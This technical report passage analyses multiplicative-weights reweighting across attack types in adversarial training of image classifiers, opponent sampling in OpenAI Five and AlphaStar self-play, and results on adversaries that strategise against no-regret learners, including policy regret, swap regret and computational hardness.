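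The six attack types combine three ways of measuring the size of a change with two ways of representing a picture. An ℓ∞ limit caps the largest change to any one number, an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and an ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of their squares. The numbers can be pixel values or the coefficients of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. A small change to the DCT coefficients can change individual pixels by more than the limit on a pixel attack allows and still be hard to see.

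Awasthi and colleagues trained one network on ℓ∞ attacks in pixels and another on ℓ∞ attacks in the DCT. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, was as follows:

| | Under pixel attack | Under DCT attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pixel attacks | 44.0% | 27.3% | 80.2% |
| Trained on DCT attacks | 11.8% | 51.9% | 74.9% |

An adversary that can choose its attack reduces the first network's accuracy to 27.3% and the second's to 11.8%. A learner that picks between the two at random, using the pixel-trained network 71% of the time, has an accuracy of about 34.5% under either attack, even if the adversary knows which network was drawn when it computes the change.

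### The algorithm and its guarantee

Let L_i(θ) be the average loss of a network with parameters θ when attack type i changes every picture. The goal is to make the largest of these losses as small as possible. All N attack types start with a weight of 1, and each round has two steps:

1. Train a network θ_t to make the weighted average of the losses, Σ p(t,i) L_i(θ), as small as possible.
2. Multiply the weight of each type i by exp(η × L_i(θ_t)).

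The learner moves second in each round and plays an approximate best response, as in Freund and Schapire's 1996 proof of the minmax theorem. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and R, and each training run gets within δ of the lowest possible weighted loss. Then after on the order of R² ln N / ε² rounds, a learner that draws one of the trained networks at random has a worst-case loss at most ε + δ above the lowest that any single network can achieve.

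The proof combines two facts. The adversary's regret is small, so for every attack type i,

average of L_i(θ_t) ≤ average of Σ p(t,j) L_j(θ_t) + ε.

And if θ* is the network with the best worst-case loss, then in every round

Σ p(t,j) L_j(θ_t) ≤ Σ p(t,j) L_j(θ*) + δ ≤ max_j L_j(θ*) + δ.

The first inequality in the second line holds because training gets within δ of the best possible weighted loss, which can't be higher than the weighted loss of θ*. The second holds because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Together, the two lines give the theorem.

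The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the losses as functions of the parameters. The difficulty of training a neural network enters only through δ, which nobody knows how to measure for a large network. The comparison with a single network is also conservative, because a random mixture can do better than any of its members, as the example with two networks shows.

If the loss is convex in the output, as cross-entropy and squared loss are, the learner can average the networks' outputs instead of drawing one network at random. Averaging never raises the worst-case loss, because the loss of the average output is at most the average of the networks' losses, and the adversary has to fool all the networks with one change to the picture instead of tailoring a change to each.

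### From the theorem to a trainable network

Full retraining in every round would be far too expensive. With six attack types, the regret bound from the start of this report requires about 360 rounds to bring ε down to 5% of R. Awasthi and colleagues used 40 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 20 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Even with perfect training in every round, 40 rounds guarantee only an ε of 15% of R. (Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, also has no upper limit, so R is finite only if something else keeps the loss bounded.)

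The practical version differs from the proof in several other ways. Each round continues training the same network, for five passes through the data on CIFAR-10 or three on MNIST. For each small batch of images, the program draws one attack type with probability proportional to its weight and trains only on that attack. On average, this moves the parameters in the same direction as training on the weighted sum of all six losses. It takes about as much computation as training on one attack type. Training on CIFAR-10 took 9.5 hours, compared with 7.7 for pixel ℓ∞ attacks alone.

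The adversary still scores all six types when it updates the weights, using a held-out tenth of the training data, so it doesn't need importance weighting. PGD finds a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one, so each measured loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If PGD is weaker for one attack type than for the others, that type gets too little weight.

The last departure is that Awasthi and colleagues average the parameters of the last three rounds into one network, because storing and running 40 networks would be impractical. They found that this works better than averaging all the rounds, probably because the early networks have barely begun to learn. In the theorem, every round's network is already close to a best response.

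Averaging the parameters of the three networks presumably works because they are successive stages of one training run and therefore similar enough. On CIFAR-10, averaging their outputs instead raised the worst accuracy over the six attacks from 39.1% to 40.5%. On MNIST, the two methods performed about equally. Awasthi and colleagues call the loss from averaging parameters negligible. Their test doesn't show how well averaging the outputs of all 40 networks, as in the theorem, would work.

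### Results on six attack types

They compared the method with two simpler schedules. Round robin goes through the attack types in a fixed order, changing with every batch. Greedy spends each whole round on the type that currently has the highest loss. The table gives the accuracy under the single most harmful type and under a union attack, which tries all six types on each picture and succeeds if any of them works:

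| | Greedy | Round robin | Reweighting, last round | Reweighting, last three averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, worst type | 34.6 ± 5.6 | 30.0 ± 1.5 | 35.7 ± 6.4 | 39.1 ± 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, union | 32.0 ± 4.6 | 29.7 ± 1.4 | 33.2 ± 6.0 | 36.2 ± 1.9 |
| MNIST, worst type | 22.1 ± 17.2 | 9.8 ± 8.7 | 57.6 ± 7.8 | 57.6 ± 8.5 |
| MNIST, union | 12.3 ± 9.8 | 3.7 ± 5.0 | 35.3 ± 4.5 | 35.9 ± 6.7 |

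Reweighting moved effort towards the most harmful attack, as intended. On CIFAR-10, this was the pixel ℓ∞ attack. Compared with round robin, the averaged network was 9 points more accurate under that attack and 7 points less accurate under the pixel ℓ1 attack.

On CIFAR-10, the evidence for the method is weaker than Awasthi and colleagues suggest when they describe it as significantly better than both baselines. The greedy and round-robin networks come from the last round only, so the fair comparison is with the last round of reweighting. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, the number behind the paper's timing results, then under the union attack reweighting's last round is ahead of greedy by about a third of a standard error and ahead of round robin by 1.3 standard errors. Either gap could easily be chance. Most of the lead over greedy comes from averaging three rounds,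 which might have helped greedy too.

That averaging also reduced the spread between runs on CIFAR-10 by about two thirds. It would have this effect if training cycled as in matching pennies, but also if the variation were ordinary training noise.

On MNIST the gaps are much too large to be chance, but the baselines seem to have failed to learn the basic task. Without any attack, greedy classified only 77% of the digits correctly and round robin 61%, with spreads of over 30 points between runs. Ordinary networks get about 99%, so the baselines had evidently learned very little in some runs. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that greedy is unstable because it ignores the second-hardest attack, which may be almost as harmful as the hardest. Their round-robin formula, as printed, would visit only three of the six attack types, though this may be a misprint. The cleanest result comes from Tiny ImageNet,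 a harder image dataset, where the last round of reweighting reached 14.0 ± 0.2 under the union attack and round robin reached 12.1 ± 0.3.

The union attack can use a different type for each picture, so it is stronger than the adversary in the theorem, which has to commit to one type, or one mixture, for the whole data set. If two attacks each fool 30% of pictures, their union fools 30% when they succeed on the same pictures and 60% when they succeed on different ones. Equalising the losses doesn't control this overlap. The averaged network's accuracy is 3 points lower under the union attack than under the worst single type on CIFAR-10, and 22 points lower on MNIST.

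### Average and maximum training

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, had already proposed two methods that don't use weights. Both run every attack on every training picture. Average training uses all the resulting pictures, which is equivalent to keeping the weights equal throughout training. Maximum training uses only the one with the highest loss, so the adversary best-responds separately on each picture and the learner trains directly against the union attack. The computation for either method grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

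On CIFAR-10 with pixel ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, maximum training reached 61.1% accuracy under the union attack and average training reached 59.4%, measured on 1,000 test images. Networks trained on a single attack reached 71.0% against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1. A network that matched both of these results could reach at most 66.2% under the union attack, so resisting both attacks lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

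Tramèr and Boneh prove that a trade-off of this kind can be unavoidable. In their example, each input has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. An ℓ∞ attack can shift all the weak features at once but can't flip the strong one. An ℓ1 attack can flip the strong feature, but this uses its whole budget. The ℓ1 attack therefore defeats a classifier that relies on the strong feature, and the ℓ∞ attack defeats one that relies on the weak features. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than guessing. Reweighting can find the best compromise in such a game, but it can't reduce the error below the game's value.

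An adversary can also combine attack types on one picture. Tramèr and Boneh attacked their network trained on ℓ∞ changes and on small rotations and shifts with a weakened version of both at once. Accuracy fell from 65.7% under the union attack to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. A probability distribution over attack types doesn't include such combinations, so a defender who wants to protect against them has to add them as separate types.

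Maximum training should be the better choice against a union attack, since it trains on exactly that objective. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found that it isn't reliably better. They trained networks on pixel ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and measured accuracy under the union of a broad set of attacks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
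|---|---|---|
| Average training | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| Maximum training | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 58.4% | 47.0% |

Multi steepest descent, the paper's own method, builds one change to the input over several iterations. At each iteration, it tries one step of each attack type and keeps the step that raises the loss the most. The resulting change can combine several attack types, whereas maximum training builds three separate changes and then picks one.

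Part of the trouble on MNIST is gradient masking, in which a network learns to defeat the search for an attack without resisting the attack itself. Tramèr and Boneh showed that training on ℓ∞ attacks teaches a network to ignore small pixel values. Its loss is then flat around most pictures, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow, even though larger changes to a few pixels still fool the network. Attacks that don't use gradients found these changes and reduced the accuracy of a network trained on all three types to about 50%. Maximum training is vulnerable to this problem because it never selects an attack that PGD wrongly found harmless. Multiplicative weights with PGD scores should be vulnerable too.

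That is a reason to treat the MNIST results of Awasthi and colleagues with caution, since all their attacks follow gradients. Restarting PGD from 20 random points lowered the averaged network's accuracy under the union attack from 35.9% to 28.1%. On CIFAR-10, the drop was only 1.6 points.

Training on several attack types is also unstable over time. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, report that accuracy under attack fluctuates from one pass through the data to the next in both maximum training and multi steepest descent. They attribute this to the shape of the combined loss, which includes the abrupt gradient changes from every attack type. In their analysis, the smoothness of the maximum loss depends on the least smooth attack type, while that of the average loss depends on the average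 smoothness across types. Their remedy weights attack types by smoothness instead of attack success, giving larger training steps to types with smoother losses.

Awasthi and colleagues didn't test whether multiplicative weights beats average or maximum training, saying that neither scales to many attack types. Their results can't be compared directly with those of Maini and colleagues, because they used a different network, twice the ℓ∞ limit, a fifth of the ℓ2 limit and three DCT attacks that Maini and colleagues left out. The clearest advantage of multiplicative weights is its shorter training time. It adds about a quarter to the time needed to train against one attack type, whereas average or maximum training with six types would multiply that time several times.

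### Weights on classifiers instead of attacks

The attack by Perdomo and Singer, described earlier, reverses the roles by putting the weights on the classifiers and having the adversary best-respond. Each picture is a separate game, so the weights can differ between pictures.

The test used five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. An attack aimed at the average of the five networks' outputs left the most resistant network with 55% accuracy, although the mean over the five was 26%. A best response to equal weights reduced the highest accuracy to 36%, and reweighting for 30 rounds reduced it to 24%. The proof guarantees a result within 0.1 of the game's value after about 640 rounds.

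The results depend heavily on how accurately the best response is computed. For five linear classifiers of three handwritten digits, Perdomo and Singer computed it exactly by checking all 3⁵ = 243 combinations of labels that the classifiers might give. Each combination corresponds to a region with flat sides, and the program finds the smallest change that moves the picture into that region. Reweighting with this exact method reduced the highest accuracy among the classifiers to 17%. Reweighting with PGD as an approximation reduced it only to 52%, making it a weaker attack than a single exact best response without reweighting, which reduced it to 30%.

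The gap between 17% and 52% shows how large the δ in such theorems can be, even for simple classifiers. Computing exact best responses is impractical for larger problems because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of classifiers. Perdomo and Singer prove that the computation is NP-hard even for linear classifiers with two labels, and they have no guarantee for neural networks.

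### Past opponents in OpenAI Five

Reweighted opponents also appear in self-play, where an agent learns a game by playing against itself. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 this way and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent played 80% of its training games against its current version and the other 20% against past versions.

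Each past version i has a quality score q_i, and the system draws it with probability

p_i = exp(q_i) / (exp(q_1) + … + exp(q_N)),

where N is the number of past versions. If the past version wins, its score stays the same. If the current agent wins, the score changes to

q_i − η / (N p_i), with η = 0.01.

After every ten training iterations, the system adds the current agent to the pool with a score equal to the highest one there.

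The rule is multiplicative weights in another form. Let x_i be the current agent's chance of beating version i. The system draws that version with probability p_i and then lowers its score with probability x_i, so the expected drop per game is

p_i × x_i × η/(N p_i) = ηx_i/N.

The p_i cancels, as it does in Exp3, so on average each weight shrinks at a rate proportional to the current agent's win rate against that version, however often the system draws it. In this report's terms, the sampler is the adversary, the past versions are its attack types and the current agent is the learner.

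Unlike Exp3, the rule has no minimum probability for each option. With 100 past versions and equal scores, one defeat reduces a version's weight by 1%, but a version with a hundredth of an equal share loses 63%. A rarely drawn version can therefore almost disappear after a few defeats. It also returns slowly if the current agent forgets how to beat it, because its score never rises and it gains share only as the other scores fall. If its weight has dropped to 1% of theirs, catching up takes about 46,000 games against past versions, even if it wins all its games and the others lose all of theirs. That is a short delay for a system that trained for ten months on many games in parallel, but it would matter for a system that plays fewer games.

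### How old opponents limit cycling

An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. After three steps the agent is back where it started, even though every version beat the one before.

In fictitious play, the agent instead best-responds to all of its past versions, drawn equally often. Starting with one round of rock, it plays paper until the paper rounds in its history make scissors the better choice, then scissors for longer, and so on. It still switches forever, but training against its past versions makes its average play converge to one third each of rock, paper and scissors.

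Even this guarantee is lost when only 20% of games are against past versions. If the current opponent always plays rock, switching to paper wins 80% of all games, even if every past version plays scissors. Old opponents help more in games like Dota 2, where an agent can learn to beat a new strategy without becoming worse against an old one. Games against past versions reward the agent for keeping the old skill, which games against the latest version don't do.

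The weights determine how large that reward is. Suppose the agent forgets how to beat one past version and its win rate against it falls from 100% to zero. If that version accounts for 1% of the games against past versions, the agent's overall win rate drops by 0.2 points, which may barely affect training. If reweighting raises its share to 50%, the drop is 10 points. With equal weights, the drop would shrink as the pool grows. However, the regret bounds for a fixed list of options don't cover a pool that keeps gaining members, so this argument for reweighting is not a proof.

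### AlphaStar's weighting by win rate

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a rule without accumulated scores. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call it prioritised fictitious self-play. If x_i is the agent's estimated win rate against past opponent i, the system draws that opponent with probability proportional to

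(1 − x_i)^c,

where a larger c concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With c = 2 and win rates of 90%, 70% and 50%, the three opponents get 3%, 26% and 71% of the games. If the agent's win rate against the first falls to 30%, that opponent's share rises to 59% as soon as the estimate catches up, however many games the agent won against it before. OpenAI Five's scores would still carry those earlier wins.

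The rule gives no games to an opponent that the agent is estimated to beat every time. This avoids games from which the agent would learn nothing, but it also produces no new evidence about those opponents, so the agent could forget how to beat them without anyone noticing. A second formula, x_i(1 − x_i), favours opponents of about equal strength. AlphaStar used it for agents that were losing almost all their games and would have learned little from the hardest opponents.

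AlphaStar's main agents played 35% of their games against themselves and 50% against past opponents chosen by the first formula. The remaining 15% were against past versions the main agents could no longer beat and against exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. Exploiters add strategies that reweighting alone can't supply, because an agent's history contains only what it has already tried. KataGo also learned through self-play and was still vulnerable to the ring attack.

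## An adversary that knows the learner's update rule

An adversary that uses multiplicative weights chooses attacks based only on past payoffs, without predicting how the learner will respond to the next attack. If the learner follows a fixed rule and the adversary knows it, the adversary can choose each attack partly for its effect on the learner's later behaviour. This earns slightly more than reweighting in a zero-sum game and can earn much more in other games.

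### Alternating attacks in the guarding game

In the guarding game, the learner can guard against only one of two attacks, A and B. Suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.2 and starts from equal weights, while the adversary alternates between A and B, starting with A.

In the first round, the learner guards against each attack half of the time, so A succeeds with probability 0.5. The learner then shifts towards guarding A, which it now does with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55. The adversary switches to B, which succeeds 55% of the time. The learner's response to B cancels its response to A, so it returns to equal weights and the pattern repeats. The average success rate is

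[1/2 + 1/(1 + exp(−η))] / 2 ≈ 1/2 + η/8,

or 0.525 at η = 0.2. Over 1,000 rounds, the adversary averages 525 successes, compared with 500 at the value of the game. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, give this example with payoffs of 1 and −1. If both sides reweighted from equal weights using exact probabilities, the adversary would average only 500.

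### Policy regret

Ordinary regret is misleading here because it holds the learner's guarding probabilities fixed. Against the probabilities the learner actually used, B would have succeeded at a rate of 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.55 in even ones, so "always B" would have totaled 525. Alternating has the same total, so the alternating adversary has no regret. But if it had used B in every round, the learner would have learned to guard B, and fewer than four attacks would have succeeded.

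Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the other side reacts. It describes an impossible situation, in which the other side responds to one sequence of choices while the player secretly makes another. (They use "adversary" for the side that reacts, which is the learner here.) Their alternative, policy regret, counts the reaction. Let g_t(i_1, …, i_t) be the payoff in round t after the attacks i_1 to i_t. The two definitions are

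regret = max over j of Σ g_t(i_1, …, i_{t−1}, j) − Σ g_t(i_1, …, i_t)

policy regret = max over (j_1, …, j_T) of Σ g_t(j_1, …, j_t) − Σ g_t(i_1, …, i_t),

where the second maximum covers a chosen set of comparison sequences. Against a frozen learner, the definitions agree if the comparison sequences each repeat one attack. In the guarding game, that is a very weak comparison. If the set includes the alternating sequence, an adversary that averages 500 successes has a policy regret of 25.

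No method keeps policy regret small against every learner. Suppose the adversary draws its first attack uniformly from five types. If that attack is noise, the learner blocks every later attack, and otherwise it blocks none. After a noise attack, all five types fail equally, so ordinary regret stays at zero. But starting with rotation would have earned about 1,000 successes in 1,000 rounds. The adversary starts with noise a fifth of the time, so its expected policy regret is about 200. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that for every adversary there is a learner of this kind, even if the adversary is compared only with strategies that repeat a single attack.

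They also show that policy regret can grow more slowly than T if the learner reacts only to the current attack and the last m. The adversary uses each chosen attack for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and gives the average payoff to an ordinary bandit rule as if the block were one round. Only the first m rounds of a block can still reflect earlier attacks. If the bandit rule's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret compared with any constant attack is at most

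τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

With Exp3 and a suitable τ, this bound grows like T^(2/3). For five attack types, m = 10 and a million rounds, the best τ is about 190 and the bound is about 0.16 per round. The result doesn't cover a learner that uses multiplicative weights, because its weights depend on every attack since the start.

### The limit in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, any plan the adversary uses can gain at most T times the game's value plus the learner's regret. A reweighting adversary gains at least T times the value minus its own regret.

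For the guarding game at η = 0.2, the learner's regret bound is ln 2/0.2 + 0.2 × 1,000/8, or about 28.5 successes. Alternating gains 24.9, so no other plan can gain much more. Even this gain would be hard to notice in a single run. If the learner uses the η that minimizes the bound for 1,000 rounds, about 0.0745, alternating gains only 9.

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis separate two sources of gain for the adversary, which correspond to the two terms of the learner's regret bound. Against a learner that follows the replicator equation in continuous time, the adversary does best by playing one mixture throughout, which it can compute efficiently. It gains at most (ln M)/η, where M is the number of learner options. Playing in T discrete rounds can add as much as ηT/8 more when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and alternating in the guarding game gains almost exactly this amount.

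In other zero-sum games, the adversary can alternate between two mixtures of attacks that average to an equilibrium mixture. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis show that some such pair gains the adversary an amount proportional to ηT if two of the learner's options are both best responses to the equilibrium mixture but give different payoffs against one of the attacks in it. The adversary gains because the learner is slow to shift between those two options as the mixture changes.

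An adversary doesn't need to plan far ahead to do well in these games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that an adversary that best-responds to the learner's current mixture in every round does as well as the best plan, to within the learner's regret bound. In the guarding game, these best responses form the alternating sequence if the adversary breaks ties in favour of A.

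### Committing to a mixture

The learner's objective may also include penalties that don't affect the adversary. Suppose guarding A lowers the learner's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.2. The zero-sum guarantees for average play still apply then, but the limit on what a planner can gain doesn't.

At the Nash equilibrium of this game, the adversary uses A 60% of the time, the learner guards each attack equally often, and half of the attacks succeed. If the adversary instead uses A 55% of the time in every round, guarding A earns the learner 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, while guarding B earns 0.45. The learner therefore shifts towards guarding B, and the success rate approaches 55%. With η = 0.1 and equal starting weights, about 543 attacks succeed over 1,000 rounds. Moving the share of A closer to 60% would raise the eventual success rate, but the learner would take longer to settle on guarding B.

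The limit of 60% is the adversary's Stackelberg payoff, the most it can earn by publicly committing to a mixture if the learner then best responds. If the learner has several best responses, the definition assumes it picks the one the adversary prefers. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a planner can get arbitrarily close to this payoff per round against any no-regret learner, meaning one whose regret per round tends to zero. They assume the learner has no weakly dominated option, meaning one that some mixture of the others always matches or beats.

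They also show that the planner can't do better than the Stackelberg payoff in the long run if the two sides' payoffs add up to a constant, the learner has only two options, or the learner has low swap regret, a stronger guarantee explained below.

### Beating the Stackelberg payoff

With three learner options, a plan that changes over time can earn more. The following game is a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with 0.1 in place of a number that shrinks as T grows. The first number in each cell is the adversary's payoff and the second is the learner's:

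| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The adversary's Stackelberg payoff is 0. It would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle.

Instead, the adversary plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner comes to prefer Left, while Middle's total falls to −500. After the switch, Left loses its small lead within 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best response, but its total doesn't return to 0 until the end. The learner spends most of the second half on Right, which gives the adversary 2 per round.

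Against multiplicative weights with η = 0.1, this plan earns the adversary about 730 points. The learner still does well by the usual measure, with a regret of only about 5.

The plan would also work against many other rules, since it relies only on the learner avoiding options with a low total payoff. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls such rules mean-based. A mean-based learner chooses an option with probability at most γ whenever that option's total payoff trails another's by more than γT, where γ tends to 0 as T grows. Multiplicative weights and common versions of Exp3 are mean-based.

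Braverman and colleagues study a case where the planner is a seller offering one item per round and the learner is a buyer whose value for the item varies randomly. Suppose the item is worth 0.5 to the buyer in half of the rounds and 1 in the others. The best fixed price, either 0.5 or 1, earns an average of 0.5 per round. But if the buyer is mean-based, the seller can earn close to 0.75, the item's entire average value. The seller gives the item away early to teach the buyer to bid high, then raises prices towards the end. The same auction works for any distribution of values.

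In this auction, the buyer sometimes gains by bidding more than the item is worth. If the seller can use only formats in which overbidding never helps, it can still earn more than with the best fixed price, but it can't always get close to the full value. Braverman and colleagues also construct a different no-regret rule for the buyer that prevents the seller from earning more in the long run than it would by charging the best fixed price.

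### Swap regret

Swap regret is how many more points the learner would have earned by replacing every use of each option with the best substitute for that option. In the three-option game, the learner mostly used Right while the adversary was using Bottom. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner about 375 more points, so its swap regret is large even though its ordinary regret is small.

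If the learner has low swap regret, the adversary can earn at most about its Stackelberg payoff, even by planning ahead. Low swap regret means that any option the learner uses often is close to a best response to the adversary's average strategy over the rounds in which the learner uses it. In those rounds, the adversary therefore earns about what it would have earned by committing to that average, which is at most the Stackelberg payoff. This holds for every option, so it holds for the whole run.

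Deng and colleagues point to a method by Blum and Mansour that turns any no-regret rule into one with low swap regret, which gives a learner a practical defence against an adversary that plans ahead. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis report that Mansour and others proved in 2022 that only learners with low swap regret have this protection in every game.

The protection applies to gains that grow in proportion to T. With two options, low ordinary regret implies low swap regret. A well-tuned multiplicative-weights learner therefore has both in the guarding game, but it still allows the 9 extra successes.

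### Finding the best plan is hard

Outside zero-sum games, an adversary may know the learner's rule exactly and still be unable to compute the best plan. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis first showed this for a learner that uses fictitious play, by translating a standard hard problem into a game. The problem is to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start.

The adversary chooses among the links of a network, and the learner chooses among its points. When the adversary chooses a link, the learner's next choice is the point where that link ends, and the adversary scores only if its next link starts there. The learner also has extra options that prevent the adversary from scoring if it returns to a point too early. The adversary can therefore score in every round only by following a route that visits every point before repeating any. An efficient way to find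 the adversary's best plan would also solve the problem of finding such a route.

That proof concerns a difference of one point over the whole game, and fictitious play isn't a no-regret rule. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove a much stronger result for multiplicative weights. For some constant c > 0, no efficient algorithm can always come within cT points of the best sequence unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. This holds even if η is as small as 1/T^0.99. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and show that letting the adversary use mixtures doesn't help.

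These results concern the worst case, in games whose number of options grows with T, so a learner can't rely on them for protection in any particular game. The adversary can compute a Stackelberg commitment efficiently, and the plan for the three-option game can be described in one sentence.

### How much the adversary needs to know

The alternating attack doesn't require knowing η or the learner's starting weights. If the learner guards A with probability q before an A–B pair, the expected number of successes from the pair is about 1 + ηq(1 − q). The excess over one is always positive, but it is small if the learner strongly favours one guard.

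The adversary needs to be right that the learner reweights, because a learner that recognises the alternation can block every attack. Randomising the order within each pair keeps the full gain against multiplicative weights, since the second attack is still the one the learner has just moved away from. But a learner that spots this pattern can block every second attack and cut the success rate to 25%. An adversary that reweights instead is guaranteed to average at least 481 successes in 1,000 rounds against any learner, if it sees the learner's guarding probabilities. Risking that guarantee to gain 9 or even 25 successes seems worthwhile only with good evidence about the learner's rule.

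Optimistic updates make the learner easier to exploit in this way. The learner counts the latest attack twice, so it overreacts after both A and B, and the adversary's average success rate rises to about 1/2 + 3η/8. At η = 0.2, an adversary that alternates between A and B succeeds in about 574 of 1,000 rounds.

A smaller η reduces the gain from alternating but prolongs the learner's early mistakes. Suppose the learner has a third option that blocks neither attack. An adversary that mixes A and B equally gains 0.5 successes each time the learner uses that option, for a total of about ln(3/2)/η. Over 1,000 rounds, this is about 2 successes at η = 0.2 and 40 at η = 0.01. Lowering η from 0.2 to 0.01 also reduces the gain from alternating in the two-option game from 25 to just over 1.

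Lowering η during the run doesn't remove the gain either. If the learner uses η = √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t, the adversary gains about 18 successes over 1,000 rounds by alternating, twice as many as against the best constant rate. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves more generally that alternating can gain an amount proportional to the sum of the learning rates, even if the learner's payoff totals contain random errors that the adversary never sees. The result requires that small changes in the learner's totals still change its mixture.

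Noise can prevent this if errors build up from round to round and η falls more slowly than 1/√t. The learner then eventually chooses one guard almost all of the time, and a single attack hardly changes its choice probabilities. With η proportional to t^(−1/4), for example, the gain in the guarding game grows like √T instead of T^(3/4), and no sequence of mixtures fixed in advance can improve on that order.
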